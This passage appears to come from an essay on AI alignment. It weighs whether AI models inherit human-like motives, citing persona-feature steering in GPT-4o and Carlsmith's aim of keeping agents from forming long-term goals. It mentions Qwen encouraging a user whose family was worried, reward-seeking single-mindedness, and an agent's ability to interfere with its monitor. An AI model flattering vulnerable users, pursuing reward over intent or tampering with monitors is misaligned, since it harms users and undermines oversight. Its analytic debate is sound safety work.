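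The point about machinery is a good objection to inferring human motives from human training text alone, but it is weaker against the evidence from models that have had further training. When researchers strengthened the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, they changed the model's behaviour, not only its ability to predict villains, so at least some of the machinery for prediction also drives behaviour. However, that evidence comes mostly from models without much outcome-based training, and the disagreement is about far more capable systems. Carlsmith's more modest goal also depends on keeping agents from forming strong long-term aims of their own, and the two sides differ mainly on whether training on long, difficult tasks will allow that.

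Being human-like, being predictable and being safe are therefore separate properties. When Qwen encouraged a user whose family was worried about them, it behaved much like a human guru and did harm. A reward-seeker might be quite predictable to someone who knew how its work would be graded, but it would be more single-minded than most people, and that could make it dangerous. The agent with the odd aversion to its monitor's name is neither human-like nor easy to predict, but it would be safe in any job where it had no other way to interfere with the monitor.
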